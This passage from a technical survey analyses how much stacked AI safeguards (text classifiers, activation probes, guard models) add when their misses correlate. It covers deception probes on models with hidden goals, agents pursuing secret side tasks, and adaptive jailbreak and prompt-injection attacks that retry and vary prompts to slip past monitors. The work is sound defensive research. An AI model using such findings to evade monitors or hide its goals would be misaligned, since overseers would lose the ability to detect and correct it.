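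Bansal and Pepe studied strong positive correlation, which restores the gain. Their baseline resembles CA-125 two years before symptoms, with an AUC of 0.7 and a recall of 18.3% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Adding an equally good but uncorrelated marker raises recall only to 27.6%. Adding a marker that is useless alone but correlates at 0.9 with the baseline would raise recall to about 52%, according to their formula.

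They give a biological reason why this can happen. A patient's current level of a marker may combine a personal baseline unrelated to disease and a recent change that is related to it. The old measurement does not predict disease by itself, but subtracting it from the current one isolates the change. The chemical-vocabulary score from the section on nested models could correct an overreacting classifier in the same way.

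This result and Pinsky and Zhu's fit the same formula, though they seem to contradict each other. Most good markers with a moderate positive correlation lie near d₂ = ρd₁, where the gain is zero. Bansal and Pepe's large gains come from markers with d₂ far below ρd₁, which perform much worse alone than their correlation with the baseline would predict.

In simulations by Vickers and colleagues, the power to detect a new marker rose with its correlation to the old one, in one setting from 90.5% at zero correlation to 97.2% at 0.5. This seems to conflict with the formula, which predicts that the gain in that setting should shrink by two-thirds. The published figures make sense only if the simulation held constant the new marker's difference between patients with the same value of the old marker. Correlation then reduces the noise but not the new information, so power rises. A developer who knows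 only d₂ from a standalone test can't assume that this difference stays constant as correlation rises.

Everything so far assumes the same correlation in both classes. Bansal and Pepe set the correlation to zero among healthy patients and varied it among patients with the disease. Adding a second marker as good as the first gave these results.

| Correlation among patients with the disease | Recall at 5% false alarms |
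|---|---|
| 0 | 27.6% |
| 0.6 | 34.9% |
| 0.8 | 40.0% |

The gain grows because agreement between the markers is itself a sign of disease. The best rule flags patients in whom both markers are high and gives less weight to a high value in only one. A logistic model that only adds the two scores captures little of this gain at high correlations. When the second marker was useless alone, this model did worse than the first marker by itself. Adding an interaction term often helped a lot, but the model still fell short of the best possible result when the correlation was high. The same correlation would weaken a veto rule, because the two safeguards would tend to miss the same harmful cases.

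Despite these results, searching for candidates with unusual correlations instead of good standalone scores may not produce a better combination. Bansal and Pepe tested this with antibody measurements from 70 people with colon cancer and 70 without. They compared pairs chosen from the ten best individual markers with pairs chosen from all 100. When they used 70 people to choose the pair and 70 to test it, the wider search gave a better top pair in only 22% of repetitions, because it mostly found patterns due to chance.

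After they enlarged the data fiftyfold by copying patient records and adding a little noise, the wider search won 89% of the time. This figure is weaker evidence than the first because copies of the same patient may have fallen into both the training and the test data, which would have favoured the wider search.

Even small correlations matter when a stack has many members. *Prospects for developing an accurate diagnostic biomarker panel for low prevalence cancers* models 40 markers for pancreatic cancer, each catching 32% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The panel flags a patient if at least seven markers are positive. If the markers are uncorrelated, it catches at least 99% of cancers while flagging 1% of healthy people. An average correlation of 0.05 lowers the share of cancers caught to 94%, and 0.15 lowers it to 84%. A developer who tested any two of those markers together would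 probably dismiss a correlation of 0.05 as noise.

### Hard cases and independent builders

Two safeguards can have correlated misses even if their developers share no code, training data or ideas. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this for software in 1985. Engineers who needed very reliable programs had proposed having separate teams write the same program and combining the versions' outputs by vote, assuming the teams would make unrelated mistakes.

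In their model, each input has a difficulty θ, the probability that a newly written version fails on it. Two versions written independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is the mean of θ², so

joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product of the individual miss rates. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose two independently built safeguards each have a miss probability of 0.02 on half of all harmful cases and 0.18 on the other half. Each misses 10% overall, so multiplying their miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. The actual joint rate is the average of 0.02² and 0.18², or 1.64%. The misses are uncorrelated within each half, but their correlation (φ) over all harmful cases is 0.07.

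John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures in a 1986 experiment. Students at two American universities, working separately from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, at least two would have failed together on about 130 inputs. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

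The experiment used random inputs and students' programs, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to safeguards. But the experiment does show that developing components separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, even when they rarely fail.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions built by different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. The second term then becomes the covariance between the two difficulties, which can be negative. If one kind of safeguard misses the two halves of the inputs with probabilities 0.02 and 0.18, and another kind with 0.18 and 0.02, they jointly miss 0.36%, well below the 1% expected from multiplying their average miss rates. A candidate that works differently from the baseline is therefore more promising than one from a different supplier, provided the difference changes which cases are hard.

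### Language models that err together

Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, random wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

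Agreement on the wrong answer is a different measure from φ. Two safeguards that can only block or allow always agree when both miss a harmful case, so the important measure for a stack is how often their misses coincide, which Yang measured directly. Under the strict count, φ ranged from 0.33 to 0.60 across the six pairs of judges, and all six correlations were statistically significant. Between the rule layer and each judge, φ ranged from −0.03 to 0.05, and none of the correlations was significant.

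Differences in difficulty among harmful actions could produce correlations as high as those between the judges. Suppose 21% of harmful actions were hard, and each judge missed half of the hard ones and caught all the others. If their misses were otherwise independent, two judges would each miss 10.5% of harmful actions and both miss about 5.2%, the figures Yang found for one pair under the lenient count.

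Mixing an easy corpus with a hard one would also create some correlation. Yang checked for this by comparing the judges within each of the three corpora, and the correlation remained. Difficulty can still vary within a corpus, and Yang's estimates were too uncertain to show how much of the overlap it explains.

Yang also tested whether the judges shared a blind spot for hidden commands. In 65 of the 560 harmful actions, the text hid the command, for example by encoding it. A shared blind spot should have made the judges miss these actions together more often than the others. They did so less often, but no pair of judges both missed more than three of the hidden commands, so the test could have detected only a strong effect.

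## Does a probe add to text classifiers already running?

The rules and judges that Yang tested all work from the text of an action. A probe works from the protected model's activations, so it may make different mistakes. But the model computes those activations from the text, so when the text is enough to determine whether a request is harmful, the activations can't add information about harm. A probe can still help if the text classifier misses information in the text, or if the text isn't enough to determine harm.

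### What activations could add

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, explain the first possibility with an encrypted document. The document and its decrypted copy carry the same information about its topic, but only the copy is useful to a reader without the key. A language model's layers can similarly make the information in a prompt easier to use. If a user writes in a language that a small classifier handles badly, the larger protected model may still understand the request, and a probe can use that model's internal representation of it. On this account, the probe's advantage should shrink as the text classifier becomes more capable, because a classifier as capable as the protected model can extract the same information from the text.

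The second possibility matters more for deception than for misuse. A conversation usually shows that a user wants help with a nerve agent, but it may not show whether the model believes its own answer. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that a monitor with access to a model's internals can outperform one that reads the transcript only on claims the transcript doesn't settle. This holds if the transcript monitor is an ideal reader, but a small classifier can also miss things that the transcript does settle.

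There are also reasons to expect no gain. Developers often train the probe and the text classifier on the same examples and labels, so a labeling mistake can cause the same error in both. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the outputs of a text classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had fine-tuned to detect harm. A probe that reproduced those outputs perfectly would add nothing to a set of safeguards that already included that classifier.

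A probe may respond to the same surface wording as a text classifier. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect conversations that could lead to significant harm. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but stopped flagging it when they removed the word "emergency".

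Probes use more than individual words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes with simple text classifiers based on features such as word counts and prompt length. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, and the best text classifier had 0.73. On a second benchmark, the probes had AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, and the text classifier had 0.64. These text classifiers are much weaker than the guard models in a deployed stack, so the margins don't show what a probe would add to that stack.

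### Anthropic's test of a probe with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues directly tested how much a probe adds to text classifiers. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, tried to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of these red-teamers had contributed exchanges to the classifiers' training data.

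The probe used activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers compared it with a small text classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and an extra-small one about a third of that size. They set every classifier and every combination to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then measured the attack success rate, the share of exchanges in which a harmful answer got through. The probe alone had a rate of about 1.4%, lower than the extra-small classifier's and almost as low as the small classifier's.

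They then combined pairs of classifiers by taking a weighted average of their logits. The probe and the small classifier together had the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Pairing the small classifier with the extra-small one helped only modestly. Adding the probe to the small classifier therefore reduced attack success more than adding a second text classifier did, at the same false-alarm rate on general chat.

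The researchers chose each pair's weight to minimise the attack success rate on the test exchanges, which favours every pair over the single classifiers. This probably made little difference to the winning pair, since equal weights did nearly as well. That result isn't evidence that the pair's errors are independent, because by the earlier formula for two correlated scores, equal weights are best whenever the scores are equally good, whatever their correlation.

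The probe also beat the extra-small classifier when each ran alone, so it would probably have been the better partner even if both had been equally correlated with the small classifier. To explain the difference, the researchers compared rank correlations, which measure how similarly two classifiers order the exchanges. The probe's correlation with the small classifier was lower than the extra-small classifier's, which supports their view that the probe uses complementary signals. But a rank correlation covers the whole ordering, while the attack success rate depends on the few harmful exchanges that score below the threshold. Two classifiers could order most exchanges differently and still miss the same harmful ones. The correlation between their misses (φ) would be more direct evidence.

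Adding a second score can halve the misses even when it is highly correlated with the first. If two equally good scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, their best combination has a separation of d × √(2/(1 + ρ)), where d is the separation of each score alone and ρ is their correlation. A miss rate of 1.4% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% corresponds to a d of about 5.3. At the same false-alarm rate, adding an equally good score with a correlation of 0.8 would reduce the miss rate to about 0.65%, and one with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to about 0.13%. Real scores are unlikely to be normal so far into the tails, so these figures are only illustrative.

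The false-alarm rates may also be less closely matched than they appear. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, although all of them refused 0.1% of WildChat. Adding the probe could therefore cause more false refusals for chemists and biologists than for ordinary users, and some of the gain might disappear if the researchers matched false-alarm rates on scientific requests instead.

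### The full system

Anthropic also had red-teamers attack two complete systems, one without a probe and one with it.

| | Cascade without a probe | Production system with a probe |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Extra-small text classifier | Probe |
| Final score | Small classifier alone | Weighted average of probe and small classifier |
| Protected model | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities found | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
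| Production traffic refused | 0.036% | 0.050% |
| Compute (previous generation of classifiers = 100) | 27.8 | 3.5 |

An attack counts as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The production system had about 5 per million attempts, compared with nearly 9 for the older cascade. But only six were found in total, one of them in the production system, so the difference could easily be chance. The production system received 198,000 of the 767,000 attempts, so if the two systems were equally vulnerable, each of the six would have had a 26% chance of being found there. The production system would then have had one or none of the six about 51% of the time (a one-sided p of about 0.5).

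Even a clear difference wouldn't isolate the probe's contribution, because the first stage, the scoring rule and the protected model all changed. The new system also refused a larger share of traffic, which could by itself make attacks harder.

The eightfold reduction in compute is much better evidence for the probe. The first stage used about 77% of the old cascade's compute, and the probe that replaces it uses almost none. The share of traffic reaching the second stage also fell from about 10% to 5.5%. Together, these changes should reduce compute from 27.8 to 27.8 × 0.23 × 0.55, or about 3.5, which matches the figure Anthropic reports.

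### Better detection or less computation?

A cascade can save compute without improving detection, so to find the probe's marginal gain, researchers have to compare the cascade with the text classifier running on every case. Cunningham and colleagues did this on the 7,000 exchanges. They sent an exchange to the small classifier only if the probe's score was high enough, and then averaged the two scores. This cascade could stop more attacks than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute.

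**High-stakes conversations.** McKenzie and colleagues compared a probe on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to text monitors with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They looked for high-stakes conversations, a broader category than misuse that can include requests for medical advice. They trained the probe on conversations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and tested it on six outside datasets that GPT-4o had labelled. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%.

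In their cascade, the text monitor examined the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, and the final score was the plain average of the two scores. The researchers varied the share of conversations it examined from 10% to 100%. The combination had a higher AUC than either part alone for all but the strongest text monitor. Adding a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model improved on the probe alone, even though that model was worse than the probe. For stronger text monitors, the main benefit was less computation. Running a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 40% of conversations where the probe was least certain worked as well as running it on all of them.

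The combination failed to beat only one text monitor, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to classify the conversation. The probe used activations from the same model, so the result fits the idea that a capable enough text monitor doesn't need a probe. The result isn't conclusive, because the combination gave both scores equal weight, and a weaker probe might have helped if its score had counted for less.

The study measures marginal gain as well as compute, but it reports the gain in AUC rather than in recall at a tolerable false-alarm rate. The routing rule also suits the test sets better than real traffic. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the median score lay near the boundary between the two classes. Where harmful requests are rare, the median conversation is clearly harmless, so the rule would send the text monitor the wrong cases.

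*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. It compares them with Gemini models prompted to classify each request. The main score is an error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, and a false alarm on a harmless cybersecurity question less than half as much. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.04%, and the selected probe had an error of 2.64% at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

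The similar totals hide large differences between the test sets.

| Test set | Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarms | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions | False alarms | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Misses | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Misses | 13.5% | 26.3% |
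| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 8.7% | 2.4% |

These figures show that Flash and the probe each caught some attacks that the other missed. Flash missed 8.7% of the known jailbreaks and the probe missed 2.4%, so the probe must have caught at least 6.3% of all known jailbreaks after Flash missed them. Similarly, Flash caught at least 12.7% of all multi-turn attacks where the probe failed. The two miss rates are equal for short attack requests, so Flash and the probe may have missed exactly the same ones.

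In Kramár and colleagues' cascade, the probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and Flash alone decides the remaining cases, so the two scores are never averaged. The best version had a lower error than running Flash on every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probe must therefore have made fewer weighted errors on the prompts it decided than Flash would have, which suggests that adding the probe improves accuracy as well as reducing cost.

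The gain is uncertain, however, because the error bars overlap and the researchers chose the best thresholds using the test data, which makes the lowest error look slightly too good. Their formula for the cascade's error bars also treats its error as a weighted average of the probe's error and Flash's. That average could never fall below Flash's 2.04%, so the formula isn't suitable for judging whether the cascade beats Flash.

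The exact size of the saving is unclear. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in the main text and about 3% in an appendix. If all prompts cost the same to check, a fiftieth of the cost fits the lower figure better. With either figure, the study is much stronger evidence that a probe can replace most calls to a text monitor than that it improves detection.

### Measuring information beyond a baseline

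Hewitt and colleagues designed conditional probing to find out what a model's activations contribute beyond a simpler source of information, and they used it to study grammar. Researchers testing whether activations encode a word's part of speech had usually trained one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, such as a vector that depends only on the word itself, then subtracted the baseline probe's score from the activation probe's score. Hewitt and colleagues call this earlier method baselined probing.

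The subtraction compares two standalone scores, so it can miss a useful contribution. Suppose the activations encode a word's part of speech only when the word is used in an unusual way. A probe on the activations would do worse than the baseline on most words, so the difference would be negative, even though the activations supply exactly the information the baseline lacks.

Conditional probing instead trains one probe on the baseline and the activations together and another on the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between these two scores is the activations' contribution. If the score is based on log-loss, it estimates

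conditional V-information = H(label | baseline) − H(label | baseline and activations).

Here H is the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that any probe in a chosen family V, such as the linear classifiers, can achieve. The result is in bits per case and counts only information that probes in V can use.

Conditional probing changed some conclusions about grammar. In ELMo, an early language model, baselined probing measured 0.20 bits of information about part of speech in one layer and 0.16 in the next. Conditional probing measured 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss was information the baseline already supplied. In the deeper layers of RoBERTa, a later model, only the part-of-speech information available from the word alone faded, which had made part-of-speech information as a whole seem to fade.

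For a stack of safeguards, the label would be harm and the baseline would be the scores of the text classifiers already running. With logistic models, this is the nested comparison described earlier, expressed as a gain in log-likelihood per case on fresh data. The earlier example improved the log-likelihood by 4.5 over 1,000 cases, or about 0.0065 bits per case.

Unlike that test, conditional probing uses the full set of activations instead of a finished probe's score, so training can find the pattern that best corrects the text classifiers' mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe to detect harm by itself, then combined it with a classifier. A probe trained to correct the baseline might have a worse standalone score but add more to the stack. Hewitt and colleagues didn't test harm detection, so using conditional probing for it remains a proposal. A developer who tried it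 would still have to measure recall at the stack's false-alarm limit.

The black-to-white performance boost applies the same idea to deception. It is the improvement in a monitor's performance when it has access to the model's internals (white-box) as well as the text (black-box). Denamganaï attributes the measure to Parrack and colleagues (2025), who used it to evaluate deception probes. To measure a probe's marginal gain this way, researchers have to compare two monitors that receive the same text and differ only in whether they also receive the probe's output. Comparing a probe alone with a text monitor alone gives only the difference between their standalone scores.

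When the monitor is a language model that receives the probe's scores in its prompt, a boost of zero may mean that the probe has no new information, or that the monitor may fail to use the scores. Fitting a regression to the probe's and the monitor's scores would help tell these apart. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) mentions one result of this kind, in which white-box tools didn't improve an AI agent that audits other models for misalignment.

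### Probes against stronger text monitors

Most later comparisons score the probe and the text monitor separately. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model stated something it believed to be false. They tested the probes on AI agents secretly working on a side task their user hadn't requested. On SHADE-Arena, a set of such scenarios, the best probe had an AUC of 98.7% and the strongest text monitor had 97.7%. On a second benchmark, BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%.

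These text monitors were language models that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become a less reliable guide to what future models are doing. A probe may add less when the text monitor can read the reasoning. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compares a deception probe with monitors that read the model's written reasoning, including one based on GPT-5. The probe and the monitors had similar F1 scores and agreed on most cases, probably because the model often wrote down its intention to deceive. Accurate monitors normally agree, but this leaves few cases in which the probe could change the decision.

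The protected model's own behaviour can also be a strong baseline. According to *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), monitors that read a model's internal states had no advantage over its behaviour at a matched false-alarm rate. A developer whose model already refuses harmful requests should therefore include those refusals in the baseline. Otherwise, a probe that detects only what the model would refuse anyway will seem to add a great deal.

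The clearest case for a probe is one where the text can't settle the question. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models that researchers had deliberately trained to have different hidden goals. Both models denied having a particular goal, but only one was lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and a text monitor was close to chance. The probe separated the lies from the true denials with an AUC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%. Nearly all of that performance is therefore a gain over the text monitor. But a model that developed a hidden goal in ordinary training might represent it differently.

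## Does a measured gain survive an attacker who adapts?

Every gain reported so far comes from a fixed set of cases. Nobody adjusted Yang's harmful agent actions to get past the safeguards, and Anthropic compared its pairs of classifiers on exchanges that red-teamers had already finished. An attacker facing a live system can see a request fail, change it and try again.

Retrying helps even an attacker who learns nothing from failure. The baseline in the first section misses 10% of harmful requests, and adding candidate B lowers the miss rate to 3%. Suppose each try is like a random harmful request from the test set and the attacker needs only one success.

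| Tries | Attacker succeeds against the baseline | Attacker succeeds with B added | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| 10 | 65% | 26% | 39 points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 78% | 21 points |
| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |

B's gain grows at first, then vanishes because the attacker eventually gets through the stack with or without B. B still raises the average number of tries the attacker needs from 10 to 33.

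Attackers who learn do better than this, because once they find a request that gets past both safeguards, they can send variations on it. B will probably catch far fewer than 70% of those variations, and the φ from the test set will then describe requests that the attackers no longer send.

Attacks left over from earlier red-teaming can also make a candidate safeguard look more useful than it is. Red-teamers designed them to get past the baseline and had no reason to evade a safeguard that hadn't been added yet, so the candidate may catch many attacks that an attacker facing it wouldn't use.

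Tests with and without adaptation can give very different results. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of prompt injection against an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks for this model on some tasks and tried them on others, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. Retrying also raised the average success rate on five selected tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

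*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), which proposes its own defence, compares existing defences by the success rate of the most successful attack on each. On one small model, these rates averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, the average was 11.5 points higher with adaptive attacks. These results show how much testing with fixed attacks can overstate a defence's strength, but they don't measure what one safeguard adds to others.

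The medical methods in earlier sections weren't designed for an opponent, because a tumour doesn't change to avoid a particular scan. Malaria is a partial exception. The most common rapid tests detect a protein called HRP2, and parasites without the gene for it escape diagnosis and keep spreading. *Impact of seasonal variations in Plasmodium falciparum malaria transmission* cites a model predicting that relying on these tests alone will quickly favour such parasites. At one Eritrean hospital, 80.8% of samples in 2016 lacked both the HRP2 gene and a related one. Unlike parasites, which change by natural selection, an attacker can study a safeguard and change tactics on purpose.

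### Three kinds of overlap

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how safeguards overlap when attacks adapt to them. They used automated attacks to try to get two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat, to produce 100 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark. Each attack was given the identity of the safeguard it faced and kept adjusting its prompts to get past it. The researchers used two families of attack, and the results below are for the first unless noted otherwise.

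Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards. One is a guard model with 8 billion parameters that checks both prompts and answers. Two are probes, one on a middle layer of the protected model and one on an early layer. A likelihood filter blocks text to which the protected model assigns low probability, and a token statistic is used to flag unusual strings. A refusal prompt is a system instruction that makes the model more likely to refuse. An aggregator runs the model on several slightly altered copies of each prompt and returns an answer from the majority. They set the adjustable thresholds to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions.

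They distinguish three quantities that researchers easily confuse.

| Quantity | How to measure it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately | Can the attacker get the same behaviours past both safeguards, using different prompts if necessary? |
| Prompt-level co-failure | Give both safeguards the same prompts | Do both safeguards miss the same prompt? |
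| Assembled-stack residual | Attack the whole stack | What gets through the system that the developer deploys? |

Suppose an attacker finds one prompt that gets a behaviour past the likelihood filter and a different prompt that gets it past the guard model. Both safeguards are vulnerable on that behaviour, but if each would block the prompt that beat the other, there is no prompt-level co-failure on these two prompts. The stack fails on that behaviour only if the attacker can find a single prompt that gets past both safeguards, and the attacker didn't search for one when attacking them separately.

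The formula for the joint miss rate in the first section assumes that both safeguards receive the same input, so using it requires measuring how often they both miss the same prompt. Researchers who attack each safeguard separately and correlate the results have instead measured whether the safeguards tend to fail on the same behaviours, possibly on different prompts.

### The correlation with no safeguard at all

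Some behaviours are easier to elicit than others, so two attacks tend to succeed on the same ones whatever safeguards they face. To measure how much correlation this creates, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times against Vicuna with no safeguard. The φ correlations between the runs were 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620.

The 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model had φ values from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five pairs exceeded the control's 0.620, by at most 0.026, which is much less than the spread between the three control values. Without the control, a developer might conclude from the φ values that these safeguards share blind spots. An automated grader decided which answers were harmful. A human annotator who checked 618 mostly difficult answers judged more of them harmful than the grader did. With the annotator's labels, none of the 15 pairs exceeded the control.

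The researchers also estimated how much of the association comes from difficulty, measured as the attack's success rate on each behaviour with no safeguard. Accounting for difficulty reduced the average φ of the 15 pairs by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. On Llama 2, φ fell by 34%, from 0.285 to 0.187. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of difficulty for software.

The Llama 2 figures are less reliable because the attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours, compared with 74% on Vicuna. With so few successes, a few behaviours can change φ substantially. The three control values on Llama 2 were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171. After two runs, no pair exceeded the control of 0.504, but that apparently clear result did not hold after the third run.

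The comparison with the control says less about overlap than it might seem to, because most of these safeguards hardly affected the attack.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Behaviours let through |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% |
| Token statistic | 74% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% |
| Aggregator | 65% |
| Guard model | 3% |

Attacking a safeguard that does nothing is the same as attacking the bare model again. Two such safeguards should therefore have a φ near 0.620, however different their mechanisms. The result doesn't show how much two effective safeguards would overlap.

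The guard model missed only 3% of behaviours here, and its φ with the other safeguards was 0.014 to 0.110. The likelihood filter missed 72%, and two safeguards with those miss rates can have a φ of at most about 0.11. The guard and the filter reached that maximum, so their low φ doesn't show independence: the filter missed essentially everything the guard missed.

### The same prompts for every safeguard

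To measure prompt-level co-failure, Alotaibi and Ahmed collected the final prompts from eight attacks on Vicuna, one on each safeguard and one on the bare model, and ran every safeguard on all 800 prompts. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe work in completely different ways, but they had a φ of exactly 1 with each other because neither blocked any prompt and the bare model's answer went through every time.

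The researchers therefore recommend including the bare model in any such test. A φ of 1 between a safeguard's failures and the bare model's means that adding the safeguard changed no outcomes. The token statistic and the middle-layer probe had φ values of 0.981 and 0.942, so they changed very few outcomes. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 prompts and had a φ of 0.071.

On Llama 2, the number of attacks blocked was a poor measure of what each detector added. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts collected for that model, but nearly all of those would have failed anyway, and its φ with the bare model was 0.965. The token statistic blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.520 because many of those would have succeeded without it.

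This experiment also allows a direct comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks. On prompts made for bare Vicuna, the aggregator reduced attack success from 76% to 54%, a gain of 22 points. On prompts made to beat the aggregator, it reduced success from 74% to 60%, a gain of 14 points. Separate attacks on each system succeeded 74% of the time against bare Vicuna and 65% of the time against Vicuna with the aggregator, a gain of only 9 points. The first two gains are rough because they come from a single run with 100 prompts each. Still, a developer who used the old attack prompts would have expected more than twice the gain that remained against a fresh attack.

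### Attacking the whole stack

A developer who has attacked each safeguard separately might predict that a stack of them will let through only the behaviours that got past every one. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this prediction by attacking six stacks as complete systems, with 300 attempts on each.

| Stack on Vicuna | Predicted leak | Measured leak | Leak of its strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
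| Likelihood filter and token statistic | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal prompt | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token statistic and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| All six without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

None of the four pairs beat its stronger member, so adding the second safeguard produced no measurable gain. The stack of six beat its strongest member by about 7 points, less than the 17 predicted from the separate results. On Llama 2, the six together let through 6.3%, which was more than the predicted 1.3% and more than the 5.3% let through by the refusal prompt alone.

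Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the prediction's errors to interactions between safeguards. Randomness in the attack could explain much of them. The prediction counts a behaviour only if the attack succeeded in every separate run, and an attack can fail once by bad luck. Two runs against bare Vicuna each succeed on 74% of behaviours, with a φ of 0.62. By the identity in the first section, both succeed on

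0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67,

or 67%. A developer who used this method for two safeguards that do nothing would therefore predict a leak of 67% when the true leak is 74%. The error of 7 points is about the same as the errors for the four pairs, which were 7 to 9 points. With six runs, there are more chances for bad luck and the error should be larger.

The prediction is too optimistic either way, but what a developer should do about it depends on the cause. If randomness is the main cause, the developer can estimate the error by applying the same method to repeated runs with no safeguard, but if interactions are, the developer can find the error only by attacking the assembled stack.

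Interactions are easier to see on harmless prompts, because no attack changes them from run to run. One test used 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. When the seven safeguards were tested one at a time, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of the prompts. The full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that the model had not refused with any single safeguard. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, the figures were 90% and 99.5%.

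A veto rule alone couldn't produce these extra refusals. They can occur here because the refusal prompt and the aggregator change how the model answers, and together they can make it refuse something it would answer with either one alone. The 60% also shows the benefit of correlated false alarms described earlier, since unrelated refusals at the same rates would have covered 81%, but the interactions more than cancelled that benefit.

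Both sets consist of prompts that resemble harmful ones or tend to provoke needless refusals, so the stack would probably refuse a smaller share of ordinary traffic. The rates are still useful for comparing safeguards, and they make the order of installation look even more important than it did in the first section. Adding the guard model to the other six safeguards cuts the leak from 57% to 2% and raises refusals of harmless prompts from 82% to 83%. Adding the other six to the guard model cuts the leak from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference of two attempts in 300, and raises refusals from 26% to 83%.

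### A second family of attacks

The guard model's result depended heavily on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested every safeguard again with a second family of attacks, which tried a median of 24 prompts per behaviour instead of 720.

| Safeguard on Vicuna | Let through, first family | Let through, second family |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |
| Refusal prompt | 75% | 7% |
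| Aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token statistic | 74% | 24% |

The smaller search can explain why the second family did worse against most safeguards, but not why it did better against the guard model. Of the attempts that got past the guard model, 55 succeeded only with the second family and 6 only with the first.

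The paper reports that 81% of the second family's attempts still failed against the guard model, but 78% failed with no safeguard. The guard's gain over the bare model was therefore about 3 points under the second family, compared with 71 under the first. The 3-point figure probably understates the guard's value, because the attacks on each safeguard started from prompts found against the bare model and then searched further, so they had more search in total.

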